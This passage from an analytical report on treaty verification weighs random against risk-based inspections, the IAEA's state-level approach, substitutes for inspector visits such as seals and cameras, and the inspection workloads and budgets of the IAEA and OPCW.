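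Random checks work best against repeated cheating. If an operator makes a declaration on each of 250 working days and inspectors check 12 of those days at random, they have about a 5% chance of catching one false declaration. If 50 of the declarations are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 94%.

### Testing random inspections in Gujarat

An experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, shows how much the choice of sites can matter. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared plants under the usual inspection regime with a treatment group that received twice as many inspections. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, so its staff could not choose which plants in the group got them.

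Doubling the inspection rate only slightly increased compliance with the emission limits among plants in the treatment group. The random inspections also found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

The experiment both added inspections and took away the regulator's choice of where to make them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. They found that the regulator concentrates inspections heavily on suspected polluters. Half of the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten.

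In simulations with this model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The threefold difference is less certain than the weak effect of the extra inspections, because it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

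The case for discretion is weaker in treaty inspection. A pollution regulator finds many violations and can learn from them which plants to suspect. Treaty inspectors confirm very few, so they have little evidence about which warning signs are reliable. A regulator can also miss some polluters and still do much of its job by reducing total pollution, whereas one missed bomb programme can defeat the purpose of a treaty. A government with many sites can choose to cheat at those that inspectors rarely visit, while a factory owner can't easily move a dirty process to a plant that the regulator trusts.

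The weak effect of the extra inspections is more relevant to treaty bodies. If an inspectorate already knows where to look, spreading additional visits evenly may achieve much less than its earlier visits did. It can test its judgement by making some visits at random and comparing their results with those of the visits it chose. Because real violations are so rare, it would have to compare lesser problems, such as serious errors in a plant's accounts. If 5% of random visits reveal a serious error, an inspectorate that makes 20 a year will find about one error a year, so it will need several years of results.

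### The IAEA's state-level approach

Under its state-level approach, the IAEA plans inspections for a country as a whole and selects them by risk, starting from the ways the country could get material for a weapon. Its older Safeguards Criteria instead list standard activities for each type of facility.

The country's safeguards agreement determines what the agency looks for. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

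For each country, a group of IAEA staff works out every technically plausible path to a nuclear weapon. In one IAEA example, a state could take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium in a declared research reactor's hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material), and turn it into metal at an undeclared plant. The staff assess what the state is technically able to do and don't judge its intentions.

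The group estimates how long each path would take. It classes paths of two years or less as "near term", two to five years as "medium term" and five years or more as "long term". Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that groups working on different countries would make the same assumptions.

Each path then gets a coverage goal, which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material such as separated plutonium. To meet these goals, staff set a detection target for every step on a path. They rank the steps by how close the material is to weapon use, how capable the state is of carrying them out, how well the agency can detect them and how many paths include them. Inspecting a step that several paths share is efficient because the same visits cover all of those paths.

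The agency can set lower detection targets for single steps than for the whole path. Suppose it has a 50% chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel, a 60% chance of detecting the work in the hot cell and a 50% chance of detecting the secret plant. If these chances are independent, the state has a 10% chance of getting through all three steps (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), so the path has 90% coverage. If ten of 100 items at the reactor are falsified, inspectors need only a third as many checks for a 50% chance of detection as for a 90% chance.

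The saving depends on how well the agency can find undeclared work. If the actual chance of detection is only 10% in the hot cell and 10% at the secret plant, coverage falls to about 60%. Detection at the secret plant may also come too late, because by then the state is already making metal for a bomb.

Once the targets are set, the group chooses measures to meet them and decides how often inspectors should use each one. It looks for visits that can serve several targets and considers how close plants are to each other. Senior managers and a committee review the result, and the group turns it into a yearly plan. Reviewers later check whether inspectors carried out the planned work and whether it met its objectives.

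By 2016 the agency had updated the 53 state-level approaches that existed in 2014, according to NTI. It has since revised the procedure, and by mid-2025 it had applied the new version to 45 countries. All 45 had the additional protocol, and the agency had concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still adapting the procedure for other countries, so it had not yet applied the new version to the hardest cases. Where the agency has applied it, the new procedure has mainly changed what inspectors focus on.

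### Complaints about discrimination and intelligence

When the IAEA presented the concept to its Board in 2013, the reaction was "decidedly vitriolic", according to Rockwood, a former lawyer at the agency. Some governments feared that the concept would let the secretariat treat countries differently for political reasons. That year, the US Government Accountability Office also noted that the IAEA had not clearly defined how it would carry out the concept or pay for it, WTTL reports.

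Russia has been the most persistent critic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), a Washington think tank, Russia questioned from 2012 whether information from third parties, such as foreign intelligence services, would make safeguards biased and subjective. In a statement reproduced by Iran Watch, Russia complains that the agency has no clear rules for handling such information.

Mikhail Kondratenkov repeated Russia's case at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a comprehensive report and makes a decision. He also argued that the agency should base its conclusions only on information it is prepared to defend in open debate.

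Many of the people a Carnegie Endowment (2012) researcher asked in Vienna thought Russia's objections were political rather than technical. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, later helped with the method. The objections still need an answer, because an inspectorate that seems to favour one group of states may lose the cooperation of the others.

On discrimination, the IAEA replied in 2014 that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It also limited itself to six factors when adapting its work to a country:

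- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the country
- the country's nuclear plants and technical abilities
- the quality of its system for accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use particular inspection measures there
- the country's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience there

This answers the criticism that the agency has no common rules, but common rules can still lead to different numbers of visits in two countries with identical plants. Cooperation and past experience also leave more room for judgement than a count of reactors does. The agency consults each government on its plan but keeps the full plan internal, so governments can't easily compare how the agency treats them. In a statement published by the EEAS, EU governments say they support the concept as a way to make safeguards more efficient and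 effective, and look forward to more information about it.

On intelligence, the agency replied that the overwhelming majority of its information comes from states and from its own inspections. It said it checks everything else and, where necessary, asks the country concerned to explain. It also promised to base its conclusions on its own verification.

Checking a tip before drawing a conclusion protects a country from a false accusation, but it does not make the choice of sites neutral. If one group of governments supplies most of the tips, inspectors may look harder at that group's rivals, even if every finding is accurate. Kondratenkov's rule would limit this influence, but it would also make some tips unusable, because a government with a source inside a secret programme would rarely allow the agency to discuss its evidence in public. An inspectorate can reduce the bias by setting aside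 enough random visits that countries without powerful enemies still face some risk of inspection.

### Replacing visits with equipment and images

Better site selection makes each visit more useful, and monitoring equipment can make some visits unnecessary. The table shows what the main substitutes can replace and the new problems they create.

| Substitute | Work it can replace | Continuing cost | New way to fail |
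|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Measuring stored items again | New seals and time to check them | Accidental damage can force inspectors to start again |
| Cameras | Visits to check that nothing has moved | Maintenance and review of footage | Something blocks the view, or reviewers miss an event |
| Remote data transmission | Trips to collect data | Secure links and data storage | The state or a fault cuts the link |
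| Environmental samples | Some visits meant to catch work in progress | Laboratory analysis | Cleaning removes traces, or contamination misleads |
| Satellite images | Trips to look for new buildings or activity | Images and analysts | A roof or tunnel hides the work |
| Regional inspectors | Part of the work on joint visits | Coordination and shared equipment | Both bodies rely on the same false result |

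The IAEA reported in 2025 that several of these methods save inspectors' time, but gave no figures for inspector-days saved. The hypothetical plants from earlier sections illustrate how large the savings could be.

Seals save the most inspection time where material stays in one place. At the plant with 1,000 drums, 12 visits a year took 276 inspector-days because inspectors measured 206 drums each time. Sealing only those 206 drums would show the operator which others it could empty undetected. If inspectors instead seal the whole store after the first visit, and nobody needs to move a drum, the other 11 visits take about two inspector-days each and the yearly total falls to 45. But if a forklift truck breaks the seal, measuring a new sample takes another 21 inspector-days.

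The IAEA has developed seals that inspectors can check on site without returning them to headquarters. By the end of 2024 it had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a defined storage area. A curtain can replace separate seals on every container, but a single failure affects everything in the store.

Cameras suit places that inspectors would otherwise have to visit often. If cameras replace eight of the 12 yearly visits to a plutonium plant, and each visit takes two inspectors two days, they save 32 inspector-days, or 64 calendar-days including travel. At the earlier rates of €700 a day for travel and €150,000 a year for an inspector with 100 field days, this saving is worth about €141,000 a year. An inspectorate with a fixed budget could use the 64 days for 16 more visits to reactors.

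If the cameras cost €300,000, last ten years and need €30,000 of maintenance a year, they cost €60,000 a year, excluding footage review. An analyst who earns €150,000 for 200 working days costs €750 a day, so 40 days of review add €30,000. The total of €90,000 leaves a saving of €51,000, which disappears if the review takes more than about 108 days. At a reactor where the same system replaced three short visits, the time saved would be worth only about €26,000 a year, though the cameras might still be needed to meet a timeliness goal.

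Software could reduce the time inspectors spend reviewing footage. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image analysis based on deep learning, a form of AI, at seven facilities in Canada, and it reported that this had substantially reduced review time. An inspectorate that relies on such software still has to test it regularly with footage of suspicious movements, because the events it misses may go unnoticed.

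The IAEA has used remote transmission since 1999 and had 278 systems at 123 facilities in 22 states by the end of 2013, not counting remotely monitored seals. A remote link saves trips and can quickly show that a device has stopped working, whereas a camera that only stores footage might be broken for months before anyone visits. In Ukraine, monitoring equipment helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at sites that the war made hard for inspectors to reach.

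The agency's surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring devices worked in more than 99.9% of uses in the year to June 2025. This is a good record for ordinary faults, but it is little guide to how well monitoring would work if a state cut the link on purpose. Headquarters would notice at once but could not know what happened next unless the state let inspectors in. An inspectorate that uses cameras to reduce its staff therefore needs enough spare inspectors to respond when several systems stop transmitting.

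The equipment also has to be replaced as it ages. The IAEA's 55,600 items cost an average of about €4,700 each. If they last an average of ten years, replacing them at their original prices would cost about €26 million a year, slightly more than the €25.0 million that the verification budget provides for instruments in 2026. For capital investment across all its work, the IAEA has €6.0 million in its 2026 regular budget and another €28.2 million in needs that the regular budget does not cover. An inspectorate that replaces staff with equipment under a frozen budget may save money for several years and then face a large bill for replacing the equipment.

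### Samples, satellites and regional inspectors

Environmental samples make surprise less important, because they can reveal work that ended before the inspector arrived. Twelve random visits a year would usually miss a week-long violation that leaves no trace. But if the work leaves particles that a sample would reliably pick up, any later visit can reveal it, although the agency must wait for laboratory results. Portable equipment at enrichment plants avoids some of the delay by letting inspectors measure uranium samples on site.

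The agency can get satellite images without entering a country or installing equipment there. It now uses radar images, which can show a site at night or through cloud, and images from satellites that pass over the same place often. Images can show that a state has put up a building or that trucks have started to arrive, but they rarely show what is happening inside. They are therefore more useful for choosing where to send inspectors than for replacing measurements of declared material.

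Regional inspectorates can provide people as well as equipment. Under the Euratom Treaty, the European Commission has its own inspectors who check civilian nuclear material in EU countries. Brazil and Argentina set up ABACC in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. The IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions in these countries, so without coordination the two groups of inspectors would repeat much of each other's work.

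Regional and national authorities have supplied cameras for joint use and software for reviewing data. The IAEA developed one of the software packages with the European Commission and authorised it for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

Sharing visits could save more. If the IAEA and a regional body each sent two inspectors on every visit to the hypothetical country with 32 sites, each body would use 216 inspector-days a year. Sending one inspector each would halve that to 108. States that belong to both bodies would gain twice, since they pay for both sets of inspectors.

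The IAEA could save even more by accepting the regional body's measurements, but it would have to guard against false ones. Suppose that ten of a plant's 100 drums are empty and regional inspectors measure 21 at random. The sample will contain about two empty drums on average, so inspectors who wanted to hide the diversion would need to falsify only two results. If the IAEA remeasured five of the 21 drums, it would have a 43% chance of finding at least one false result. For a 90% chance, it would have to remeasure 14, which would use up most of the saving. IAEA inspectors could keep more of the saving by choosing the drums themselves and watching their regional colleagues measure them.

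## Checking coverage of nuclear facilities against a growing workload

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verification activities at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. Between 2015 and 2025 the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about 25% and the number of facilities by about 10%. The agency's field work and inflation-adjusted budget have grown much less, so its inspectors either have become more efficient or are checking less.

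The mismatch is an old one, which Kessler had already described in 1989.

### Visits, days and money since 2017

An undated IAEA fact sheet on the American Nuclear Society's website gives an unusually full set of figures for one year. Its counts match those for 2018. The agency then had 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards at 1,314 facilities and other locations. The table adds figures for 2021 from World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels* and for 2023 from an IAEA summary. Dashes mark missing figures.

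| Year | Facilities and other locations | Field activities | Calendar-days in the field | Verification budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 2,843 | about 13,700 | – |
| 2018 | 1,314 | 3,011 | 13,612 | €138.7 million |
| 2019 | – | – | – | €142.9 million |
| 2021 | over 1,300 | over 3,000 | over 14,600 | – |
| 2023 | over 1,300 | 3,136 | 14,302 | – |
| 2024 | over 1,380 | over 3,150 | – | – |
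| 2025 | over 1,400 | nearly 3,000 | – | €171.4 million |

The "other locations" in the table are places outside nuclear plants that use small amounts of nuclear material. The IAEA counts the accounting areas that contain them, so one entry can cover several premises. The table leaves out the 2,135 days inspectors spent in quarantine in 2021 because including them would create a false peak.

Comparisons with the 1980s need particular care because today's total includes complementary access visits, which the agency could not request until its Board approved the model additional protocol in 1997. These visits made up only 6% of the total in 2018, but comparisons with earlier decades should count only inspections.

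The verification budget rose by about 24% between 2018 and 2025, roughly as much as consumer prices in the euro area, so the 2025 budget bought about as much as the 2018 one. The 2018 figure in the table is adjusted for that year's exchange rate. Compared with the €142.0 million that members originally approved for 2018, the 2025 budget bought about 3% less. Both comparisons are approximate because most of the money goes on salaries, which don't always follow consumer prices.

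According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), spending from voluntary contributions rose from €18.9 million in 2018 to €20.2 million in 2019, mainly because of work on the safeguards computer system rather than visits.

### Effort per site

The next table compares effort with workload at the start and end of the series. The 2025 figure for material, about 249,000 significant quantities, is an estimate. It assumes that material grows by 25% over ten years at an even pace, which is about 17% between 2018 and 2025.

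| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field activities per site | 2.29 | 2.14 | −6% |
| Verification budget per site, in 2025 prices | €131,000 | €122,000 | −7% |
| Verification budget per significant quantity, in 2025 prices | €810 | €690 | −15% |

Nearly all of the fall in activities per site came in 2025, when inspections in Iran largely stopped. In 2024 the agency still carried out about 2.28 activities per site, almost exactly the 2018 figure.

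Days in the field rose by 5% between 2018 and 2023, while the amount of material probably rose by about 12%. There were 4.6 calendar-days per activity in 2023, based on exact counts rather than the rounded figures, which gave 4.7. The ratio had fallen from 4.8 in 2017 to 4.5 in 2018, so most of that drop remained in 2023.

The IAEA's safeguards department has around 870 staff, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites, according to an IAEA bulletin. If those 275 did all the field work in 2023, each spent an average of about 52 calendar-days in the field. That figure is a better basis for planning than the earlier estimate of 44 days, which assumed 320 inspectors. Each inspector has about five sites to cover.

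### What happened to the results

The best test of coverage would be the share of facilities where inspectors met their quantity and timeliness goals. The IAEA checks its own performance by reviewing its yearly plans for countries before and after inspectors carry them out. In 2019, reviewers examined 21 of these plans, and separate teams reviewed the agency's evaluations of five countries. The safeguards department reports the results to its senior managers, while the agency publicly states its conclusions about countries.

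In one publicly known case, the IAEA missed its timeliness goal because it had lost access, not because it lacked inspectors. In July 2025 it reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification of Iran's declared stock was overdue.

The number of countries that receive the broader conclusion, that all of their nuclear material is in peaceful use, is easier to follow.

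| Year | Countries with a comprehensive agreement and protocol | Broader conclusion | No broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 131 | 69 | 62 |
| 2022 | 134 | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 62 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 62 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

The agency has reached the broader conclusion for six more countries since 2019, but the backlog has not shrunk because seven more have become eligible by adopting the protocol. A shortage of analysts could be part of the reason, but many countries have also contributed to the delay. In 2019 the IAEA identified 19 that had not yet submitted their first report on nuclear material or their first declarations under the protocol. Many of the countries still waiting have very little nuclear material, so finishing their evaluations would add little to the amount of material covered.

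The number of countries for which the agency reaches any conclusion is an even worse guide to its resources. The agency reached conclusions for all 189 countries where it applied safeguards in 2023, but for only 175 of 190 in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The number fell mainly because the agency stopped drawing conclusions for countries that still used the original small quantities protocol. It rose to 179 in 2025 as more countries changed their protocols.

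The IAEA's report for 2018 stated that the effort required to meet its legal obligations "continues to increase". In 2019 and again in 2023, the IAEA reported that nuclear material, facilities and agreements had all increased but that its funding had not risen to match. It said greater efficiency had made up the difference. In 2019 it claimed to be "maintaining or strengthening" its effectiveness, while in 2023 it claimed to be strengthening it "wherever possible". The later claim is weaker, though the change may be only a matter of drafting.

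The agency's account may be biased in either direction. A body that wants more money has reason to stress its workload, but it also has reason not to admit that its inspections have weakened.

Outside reviewers disagree about whether the funding is sufficient; Shea judged that it was, but Findlay did not. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office criticized the planning of the state-level approach, but that criticism does not show that inspectors were missing their goals.

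### Greater efficiency, thinner checks or a shift to Iran

The agency has become more efficient, but some of its largest savings probably predate 2021. Under integrated safeguards, it inspects declared plants less often and less intensively in countries that have the broader conclusion. It used this system in 69 countries in 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website on nuclear disarmament, and in 70 in 2023. Adding one country can't explain how the agency kept up with two years of growth in its workload.

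Equipment could have saved more time recently. The table compares some of the agency's counts, but its 2018 figure for seals is the number installed, while the later figures are the numbers inspectors verified.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals | 24,800 | 26,000 | over 24,000 |
| Nuclear material and environmental samples | 968 | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
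| Commercial satellite images | – | 1,768 | over 2,800 |

The agency bought at least 58% more satellite images in 2025 than in 2023, but these can't replace measuring declared material. The number of cameras fell by 12% between 2018 and 2023, partly because in June 2022 Iran had the agency's equipment for monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal removed. Any time cameras have saved since 2018 must therefore come mainly from better cameras and faster review of the footage.

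Checks could have become less thorough even if the number of visits stayed the same. Suppose the plant with 100 drums, ten of them empty, grows by 25% to 125 drums, the number of empty drums stays at ten, and inspectors still measure 21 on each visit. Their chance of finding an empty drum falls from 92% to 85%. Measuring 26 drums would keep it above 90%.

The extra material may add less inspection work than its quantity suggests. Much of the growth is probably spent fuel, which reactors produce every year and operators can keep in sealed stores. If the seals remain intact, a large store takes little more time to inspect than a small one. Without counts of the items inspectors measure, outsiders can't tell whether inspectors are checking a smaller share of the material.

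The Iran nuclear deal drew some money and staff away from other work. The safeguards department has a separate office for verification in Iran. Between 2017 and 2019, members gradually moved €5.2 million of the annual cost of monitoring the deal into the regular budget. If they did so in three equal steps, the 2019 step took up about 40% of that year's increase in the verification budget, leaving the rest to cover inflation and growth in all other verification work.

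If work in Iran had been drawing inspectors away from other countries, its end should have allowed more visits elsewhere. The 2025 figures don't show whether it did. Total activities fell by at least 150 from 2024, and Iran was largely closed to inspectors for just over half the year. If Iran had previously accounted for about 280 activities a year, its closure explains the whole fall. If it had accounted for more, the agency made more visits elsewhere, and if it had accounted for fewer, other countries lost visits too. The agency also can't reassign inspectors immediately, because each government has to accept them first.

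The evidence on the number of visits best fits greater efficiency. Between 2018 and 2024, the agency maintained its visits per site while its budget stayed about the same after inflation. It is still unknown whether each visit was as likely to find a violation.

### Why a clean record proves little

The IAEA found no sign that declared nuclear material had been diverted from peaceful use in the countries for which it drew conclusions in 2023. This result does not show how good the inspections were, because even poor inspections would have found no diversion if nobody was cheating.

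Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some government diverts nuclear material. An inspectorate that detects 90% of diversions has a 63% chance of detecting none in ten years, while one that detects 45% has an 80% chance. Ten years without a detection are therefore slightly more likely under the weaker inspectorate.

Deterrence can reverse this. If the stronger inspectorate lowers the yearly chance of a diversion to 1%, its chance of ten clean years rises to 91%. Analysts can't interpret the record without knowing how many governments would have cheated under weaker inspections, and nobody knows that number.

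A clean finding may also be correct but leave out the most serious violation. The IAEA considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in Syria in 2007 was a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It still concluded for 2023 that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful use. Syria has no additional protocol, so that conclusion covers only declared material.

An inspectorate can learn more about how well it detects problems by testing itself on cases where the answer is known. The IAEA's laboratories already do this through regular comparisons that check the quality of their results. The agency could do something similar in the field by asking a cooperative operator to set up discrepancies without telling the inspectors. If inspectors found 27 out of 30, their detection rate under those conditions would probably be between about 73% and 98%. This range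 is wide, and the test can't show whether inspectors would find a secret plant, but it measures detection more directly than decades of clean reports.

### New reactors, fuel plants and repositories

Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power. Small modular reactors could make the workload grow faster than the amount of nuclear material, because they may spread that material over more sites. One large reactor with spent fuel needs four visits a year to meet a three-month timeliness goal. Ten small reactors at ten separate sites would need 40 visits, even if they held the same total amount of fuel.

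If each visit took two inspectors one day on site and one day of travel, 100 such sites would need 400 visits and 1,600 calendar-days a year. That equals 11% of the agency's field days in 2023, or the work of about 31 inspectors. Cameras and longer timeliness goals could reduce the total considerably.

Some new reactor designs also make the fuel harder to measure. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in an ordinary reactor, but a pebble bed reactor contains a very large number of small fuel balls. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in a liquid, so inspectors would have no items to count and would have to compare recorded amounts with measured ones, as they do at plants that process powders and liquids. The IAEA is also preparing for floating reactors and microreactors.

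Designers can reduce inspectors' work by planning for inspections before construction. A camera mount or measuring point is cheap to include in a drawing but may be expensive to add to a working plant. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes a training day on safeguards for new reactor designs at the IAEA's 2026 safeguards symposium. Xinhua reports that Aparo, at the symposium, named closer cooperation with industry and regulators on such designs as one of the main advances since 2022. The benefit depends on developers accepting changes while their designs can still be altered.

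Japan is building a plant to make fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Such plants need far more inspection than reactors. The model agreement would allow up to about 2,120 inspector-days a year at a hypothetical plant that handled five tonnes of plutonium annually. If inspectors spent a day travelling or resting for each day on site, using the whole allowance would take about 30% of the calendar-days the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023. Even with that much inspection, a measurement uncertainty of 1% would amount to 50 kg of plutonium, or six significant quantities.

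The IAEA therefore plans to rely heavily on unattended instruments at the Japanese plant and to transmit their data remotely. By mid-2025 it had built and tested four systems to measure plutonium fuel inside sealed work enclosures called glove boxes. Japan now expects to finish the main building by the end of March 2028. Inspectors are already visiting the site to check construction against the plans, so the plant has been taking up their time for years before making any fuel.

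Finland and Sweden plan to seal spent fuel in containers and bury it deep underground. Inspectors can't easily measure the fuel again after burial, so they have to verify it beforehand and then make sure nobody diverts it on the way to the repository. In August 2025 the IAEA expected Finland's encapsulation plant, which will seal the fuel, to open by early 2026. Sweden expected to start building its own in 2028. The agency is developing a scanner that can examine spent fuel without an inspector present, and a system that analyses monitoring data almost as soon as it arrives. It is also running computer simulations to see whether muons, particles that can pass through rock, could produce images of a repository.

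Closing old plants won't quickly offset this new work, because the IAEA keeps applying safeguards at a closed facility until it confirms that the facility is decommissioned for safeguards purposes.

If the number of sites keeps growing by about 1% a year and costs rise by 3.8% a year, the agency's frozen budget will leave it with about 9% less to spend on each site in 2027 than in 2025, after allowing for inflation. That would be a larger fall than over the previous seven years.

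## Checking coverage of chemical plants and suspected weapons sites

Coverage is easier to calculate for chemical plants than for nuclear ones, because the OPCW publishes both how many plants its inspectors could visit and how many they did visit. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 civilian plants open to inspection at the end of 2024. Its inspectors visited 200 that year, or 3.9%. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides plants into four classes, and inspectors visit some classes far more often than others.

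### The four classes of plant

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous each chemical is as a weapon and how much industry needs it. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin, which have almost no peaceful use. Countries may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some industrial uses, including some that are ingredients for weapons. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics.

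The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plants that make organic chemicals outside the three schedules. It excludes plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. Most OCPFs pose little risk, but some have equipment that a state could switch to making a weapon.

The convention lets inspectors visit Schedule 1 plants as often as the risk justifies, but limits routine visits to any other plant to two a year. It also limits the combined number of visits to Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs in one country to three a year plus 5% of the plants the country has declared in those two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 plants. If it has 1,000, inspectors can visit each plant at most once every 50 years on average, however large the OPCW's budget is.

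At the end of 2024, 430 of the 5,502 plants that countries had declared were too small for routine inspection. More than half of the 430 were Schedule 2 plants.

The OPCW uses a risk assessment to choose Schedule 2 plants. For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), it makes a random draw, weighted to spread visits fairly across regions and to reflect what it knows about each plant. A plant that has been inspected before is less likely to be drawn again. If a site has plants of more than one class and inspectors have visited under the rules for one of them, the OPCW counts the whole site as inspected when it makes the draw. This leaves more visits for sites that haven't been inspected, but an operator who has just had a visit can also infer that another one soon is unlikely.

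### How often each class gets a visit

The next table compares the OPCW's visits in 2025 with the number of inspectable plants at the end of 2024. The last column uses inspector-days from 2024.

| Class | Inspectable plants | Visits in 2025 | Coverage | Average interval between visits | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 21% | 4.7 years | 18 |
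| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 130 | 2.9% | 34 years | 8 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years | 11 |

If every OCPF had the same chance of selection each year, each would have about a 26% chance of at least one visit in ten years. The chance would rise to 29% if the draw never picked the same plant twice in that time. The draw is weighted, so the actual chance varies by plant.

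The chance of finding a violation is lower still. If a visit to an OCPF found half of all violations, the chance of detecting one that lasted ten years would be about 14%. Even if visits found every violation, the yearly chance of detection would be 2.9%. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, that chance alone would deter a government from cheating only if it expected to lose about 33 times what it would gain.

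Giving each "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) a 50% chance of a visit within ten years would take about 298 visits a year instead of 130. At the 2024 average of 8.3 inspector-days per visit, the extra 168 visits would need about 1,400 inspector-days, which would raise the OPCW's total for all inspections and missions 40% above its 2024 level.

Schedule 3 plants receive slightly less coverage than OCPFs, although the convention treats Schedule 3 chemicals as more dangerous. Ten visits a year are too few to conclude much from this difference. Raising Schedule 3 coverage to 5% would take nine more visits, or roughly 90 inspector-days.

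The inspectors' workload can also change when the total number of visits does not. Inspectors made 200 visits in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 these included 42 visits to Schedule 2 plants and 137 to OCPFs. In 2025 they moved seven visits from OCPFs to Schedule 2 plants, which take more than twice as long to inspect. If each type of visit took as long as in 2024, the change added about 3% to the inspectors' work.

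The 200 industry inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. In 2024, 80 countries had inspectable plants, so about half of them probably had no industry inspection in 2025.

### From 241 inspections to 80 and part of the way back

The table's figures for inspections completed up to 2024 come from the OPCW's report for 2024. The other figures come from its budget decisions and the Director-General's statement of March 2026. Dashes mark missing figures.

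| Year | Planned | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | – | 241 each year |
| 2020 | – | 82 |
| 2021 | – | 80 |
| 2022 | 180 | 160 |
| 2023 | 200 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 | 45 by early March |
| 2027 | 241 | – |

In the budget for 2022 and 2023, member states planned a gradual recovery from the pandemic and expected to return to 241 inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2021). They then held the number at 200 for two years. From 2020 to 2025, inspectors made 528 fewer visits than they would have at the old rate of 241 a year. That shortfall equals more than two years of inspections at the old rate, and returning to that rate would not make it up.

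The pandemic explains the fall in 2020 and 2021, but a tight budget is a more likely reason for planning only 200 inspections in 2025. The Director-General warned in the 2022–2023 budget that the OPCW's regular budget was shrinking every year in real terms. For 2026, the negotiators aimed for zero nominal growth, and a late draft of the budget provided for 210 inspections.

India objected to that number. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, it argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without exceeding zero nominal growth, and that members had already decided on this number in 2023. It repeated in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* that 241 would restore the earlier level rather than increase it. India also wanted the OPCW to save money on administration, and suggested that if funds ran short in 2027, the organisation could pay for the inspections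 from its 2024 balance. That balance consists mostly of dues that arrived too late to spend that year.

The budget figures support India's argument that the cost is small. Between 2026 and 2027, the planned number of inspections rises by 31 and the verification budget by €963,000, or about €31,000 for each extra inspection. This is about a fifth of the €158,000 average calculated earlier, which includes fixed costs. The true cost could be lower if part of the increase covers higher prices, or higher if the OPCW expects to save money elsewhere in verification.

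At that rate, the 31 inspections missing from the 2026 plan would have cost about 1.2% of the year's total budget. The balance from 2023 was €3.4 million, more than three times that cost. Members put €1.75 million of it into a fund for cybersecurity and the security of the OPCW's buildings, which intruders had entered in 2021. They had good reasons, but they could have afforded more than 210 inspections.

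Adding 31 visits would require staff time as well as money, about 345 inspector-days at the 2024 average of 11 per visit. The OPCW can save some travel by sending a team to several plants on one trip. It made 60 such trips in 2019 and 54 in 2024, 12 of which crossed a border. If each 2024 trip covered at least two plants, these trips accounted for more than half of that year's industry inspections, so there may be limited room for further savings.

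The British government also supports the return to 241. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, it welcomed the number agreed for 2027 and called for adequate resources for verification.

By early March 2026, 19% of the way through the year, inspectors had completed 21% of their annual plan. Even so, the OPCW's Director-General warned that they might not be able to finish it, citing worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. The planned December pause added to the risk.

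The plan for 2027 is also uncertain. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision, dated 7 October 2026, on a new draft of the 2027 budget. Members had agreed on 241 inspections a year earlier, before the cash crisis.

### What industry inspections find

The 200 industry inspections in 2024 produced no "uncertainties", which appears to be the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance, but inspectors found 11 cases that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200 visits, they recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Three of the 137 visits to OCPFs were unnecessary because the country had made a mistake in its declaration and the plant was not open to inspection.

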